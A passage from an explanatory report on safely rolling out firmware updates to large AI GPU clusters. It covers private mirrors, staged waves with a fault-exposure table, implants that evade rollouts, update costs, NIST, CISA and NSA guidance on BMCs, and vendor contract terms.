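2. Compare the package's hash with a value from a second source, such as a signed security bulletin or another customer who downloaded the same release. A hash on the download page is no use here.
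3. Copy the package to a private mirror, and let servers install only from there.
4. Install it on a few isolated test servers and run real work on them for several days.
5. Roll it out to the cluster in waves.
6. After each wave, use attestation to check that every server reports the expected hashes.
7. Keep a recovery image, and practise restoring a server with it before anyone needs it.

Step 2 can catch a special image that somebody with Corvane's key made for one victim, but not malicious code in an ordinary release.

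The mirror in step 3 is a file server under the operator's control. It keeps a new release from reaching servers until somebody approves it, and it records which file the operator installed and when. If researchers later find a back door in version 3.2, the operator still has the file and can list the servers that received it. Operators can also restrict fwupd to firmware on their approved list. They should leave its OnlyTrusted setting on, though they may be tempted to turn it off when installing from a mirror. An attacker who controls the mirror could hold back a fix, so someone should regularly compare the mirror's contents with Corvane's list of releases.

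The test servers in step 4 need the same boards, drives and cards as the rest of the cluster. They also need to be under load, because an idle GPU server rarely shows the faults that appear after six hours of training. The test servers should be on a separate network with no real passwords or model weights, because the update may be malicious.

Operators can't always roll back a firmware update. Cyber Security News reports that a Hopper server in one of NVIDIA's confidential computing modes can't return to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier once it has 1.8.0. If 1.8.0 causes problems, the operator has to wait for a newer release. Before the first wave of a rollout, administrators should check whether they can reverse the update, and test it for longer if they can't.

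### A rollout in three waves

Suppose an operator updates a cluster of 10,000 servers in three waves a day apart, first 100 servers, then 1,000, then the remaining 8,900. Engineers notice a fault 30 hours after the first wave.

By then the first two waves have the new firmware, so 1,100 servers have the fault. The operator cancels the third wave, which was due at hour 48. If the operator had updated all 10,000 servers at once, they would all have the fault. At half an hour per server, a team of ten could repair 1,100 servers by hand in about a week and a half, but would need three months to repair 10,000.

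Staging the update leaves 9,900 servers with the old flaw through the first day and 8,900 through the second, even if the release has no faults. That comes to 18,800 server-days, or an average of 1.9 days per server. When the fault appears, the 8,900 stay unpatched until Corvane corrects the release, as do the 1,100 updated servers if they go back to the old version.

The gap between waves turns out to matter more than their size:

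| Schedule | Faulty servers, if noticed after 30 hours | If noticed after 50 hours | If noticed after 90 days | Average wait for a good fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |
| Waves one day apart | 1,100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.9 days |
| Waves three days apart | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 5.6 days |

With one-day gaps between stages, a fault that takes 50 hours to notice reaches every server. Three-day gaps would have limited it to 100 servers, but left servers exposed to the flaw being patched for nearly four more days on average. The longer gaps seem better for most flaws. HPE's customers had already waited at least 20 days after the EDK II advisory, so a few more days with network boot turned off would add little risk. If attackers are already using the flaw and there is no other protection, the longer gaps are a bad choice, and the operator might cut them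 to a few hours and accept more risk of a broken cluster.

Small waves also miss rare faults. If a release breaks one server in 500, ten test servers have about a 2% chance of including a broken one. The chance is 18% for the first wave of 100 and 89% for the first two waves together. A careful operator may therefore find the fault only in the second wave, which is a good reason not to go straight from 1% to the whole fleet.

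On GB200 hardware, a wave should probably consist of whole racks, because NVIDIA expects the firmware in a system to match its recipe. Six racks contain 108 compute trays, which is close enough to 1%.

### Why waves miss quiet implants

Releasing an update in waves works only if the first servers show a problem before the last ones get the update. A crash alerts operators because the server stops responding and jobs fail. An attacker who writes an implant tries to avoid such symptoms, so waves are less likely to catch it.

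A staged rollout could miss malware like ShadowHammer's, which stayed inactive on machines outside its target list. That campaign ran for about five months, while a three-wave rollout finishes in two days. An attacker who has read the operator's maintenance calendar could set an implant to activate a week after the last wave.

Waves do let operators compare updated servers with those still waiting for the update, and operators could do this more. The two groups are otherwise nearly identical, so if the BMCs in the updated group start contacting an address that the other group never contacts, something in the update is probably responsible. This comparison would miss an implant that stays dormant until the rollout ends.

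Waiting to install an update can also help, because other customers may find the problem first. OPSSHIELD discovered the fake cPGuard update within 12 hours, so a customer who held every release for a day would have avoided it. But if all of Corvane's large customers wait a week, its small customers will install first, and they are the least likely to examine a network card's traffic.

### What an update costs

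Operators rarely publish what updates cost them, so the best available figures are rough. An hour out of service per server for each release seems a reasonable assumption, since updating the BMC alone can take 25 minutes. With six releases a year, 10,000 servers would lose 60,000 server-hours, or about 0.07% of the year's capacity. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour and eight GPUs per server, that is $960,000.

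The lost computing time can be several times higher than the updated servers' own downtime, because taking a few servers offline stops the whole training job they belong to. Updating a job's servers in three waves could stop it three times. Operators can avoid most of this by putting all of a job's servers in the same wave, or by updating servers between jobs.

Setting aside ten eight-GPU servers for testing all year would cost about $1.4 million at the same price, more than the downtime. Most operators would want to run low-priority work on them between tests, as long as the servers stay isolated.

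Someone then has to read the advisories. TecnoAndroid's *Eclypsium, le falle più sfruttate arrivano da software di terzi* reports that 23 infrastructure vendors published 373 of them between 15 October and 19 November, covering 3,880 flaws. If an engineer needed 20 minutes to decide whether each advisory mattered, that would take 124 hours, or about three of the five working weeks. No cluster has equipment from all 23 vendors, but some have suppliers that aren't on the list.

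### What current guidance asks

NIST published SP 800-234, its security guidance for high-performance computing, on 4 May 2026. It adapts 60 controls from SP 800-53, the agency's general catalogue, to the kind of systems that run AI work. SP 800-53 requires operators to test firmware updates for side effects before installing them, but also to install security updates within a period that each organisation sets for itself. Operators therefore have to decide how much testing they can fit into that period.

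When CISA listed the AMI BMC flaw in June 2025 as one attackers were already using, it gave US civilian agencies three weeks to deal with it. Cyber Security News suggests that AI data centres inventory their GPUs and BMCs in the first 30 days, and isolate management networks and patch BMCs by day 60. That schedule is fine for a new programme but too slow for a BMC flaw under attack.

The NSA and CISA published joint advice on BMCs in 2023. They want operators to:

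- change default BMC passwords and give each administrator a separate account
- put BMCs on their own isolated network, and limit which machines can reach it
- check for BMC updates routinely, because they often arrive separately from other updates
- watch for unexpected changes in BMC firmware
- treat an unused BMC as one that somebody may switch on some day

The last of these is easy to forget. An operator who manages servers entirely through the operating system may never log in to the BMCs, but an attacker can still reach them.

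In the same month CISA ordered civilian agencies to take management interfaces off the public internet, or put strict access controls in front of them, within 14 days of finding any exposed. NIST's 2024 guide to the structure of high-performance computers divides the system itself into four zones, for user logins, management, computing and storage, so that a stolen user account doesn't give direct access to the machines that control the others. The private mirror and the update controller belong in the management zone.

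Sarvepalli, writing for CERT/CC, advises cloud providers to confirm that their virtual machines enforce dbx, the Secure Boot revocation list. In a 2026 notice on other UEFI flaws, Sarvepalli also recommends monitoring boot settings for changes.

### What buyers can put in a contract

An operator has the most influence over a vendor before buying its hardware. Some of the worst problems, such as a flawed check in read-only memory, can't be fixed afterwards.

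Operators can reasonably start by asking vendors for independent review of their firmware. Anthropic used AI code review to find a flaw in Caliptra, the open root of trust, that could have let a chip run unverified firmware after an update, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). If a design that anyone can read still had such a flaw, a closed one probably deserves at least as much suspicion. In the same tests, the model found 11 of 21 known bugs when given only the source code, and 20 when researchers also supplied the rule that each bug broke. This suggests that contracts should require vendors to give reviewers both the code and a written list of the rules it must obey, such as "never run an image before checking its signature".

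Under the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. scheme, approved outside laboratories examine a vendor's firmware and publish a short report tied to the hash of the version they examined. The vendor pays once and every customer can read the report, which helps small buyers. A report on version 3.1 doesn't cover 3.2, so the contract should also require a review of later changes.

Component lists would shorten the search for affected firmware when a shared library turns out to have a flaw. In the five weeks that Eclypsium studied, 33 of the 38 advisories on flaws that attackers were known to exploit concerned third-party components. Cyber Security News mentions two flaws in U-Boot, a boot loader inside the BMC firmware of NVIDIA's DGX B200. A buyer with a current list could search it for "U-Boot" the same day. The list has to be updated with every firmware release to stay accurate.

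Buyers should also ask what happens when a key leaks or an old image turns out to be dangerous. CERT/CC explains that the eleven forgotten boot loaders stayed trusted for years because nobody had revoked them. Corvane could promise to tell customers within a day or two of discovering a stolen key, supply replacement firmware before revoking the old firmware, and pay for new cards if the key is in fuses and can't be replaced. Vendors will resist the last promise because it could be ruinously expensive, but the buyer would at least learn from their answer how many spare root keys the card has.

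The EDK II case suggests that buyers should also ask for deadlines. For as long as the buyer expects to run the hardware, a contract could require Corvane to ship a fix within, for example, 60 days of a critical flaw becoming public in code it uses. An owner of an older Supermicro board who has to request the firmware update for CVE-2026-97631 may never learn that the update exists.
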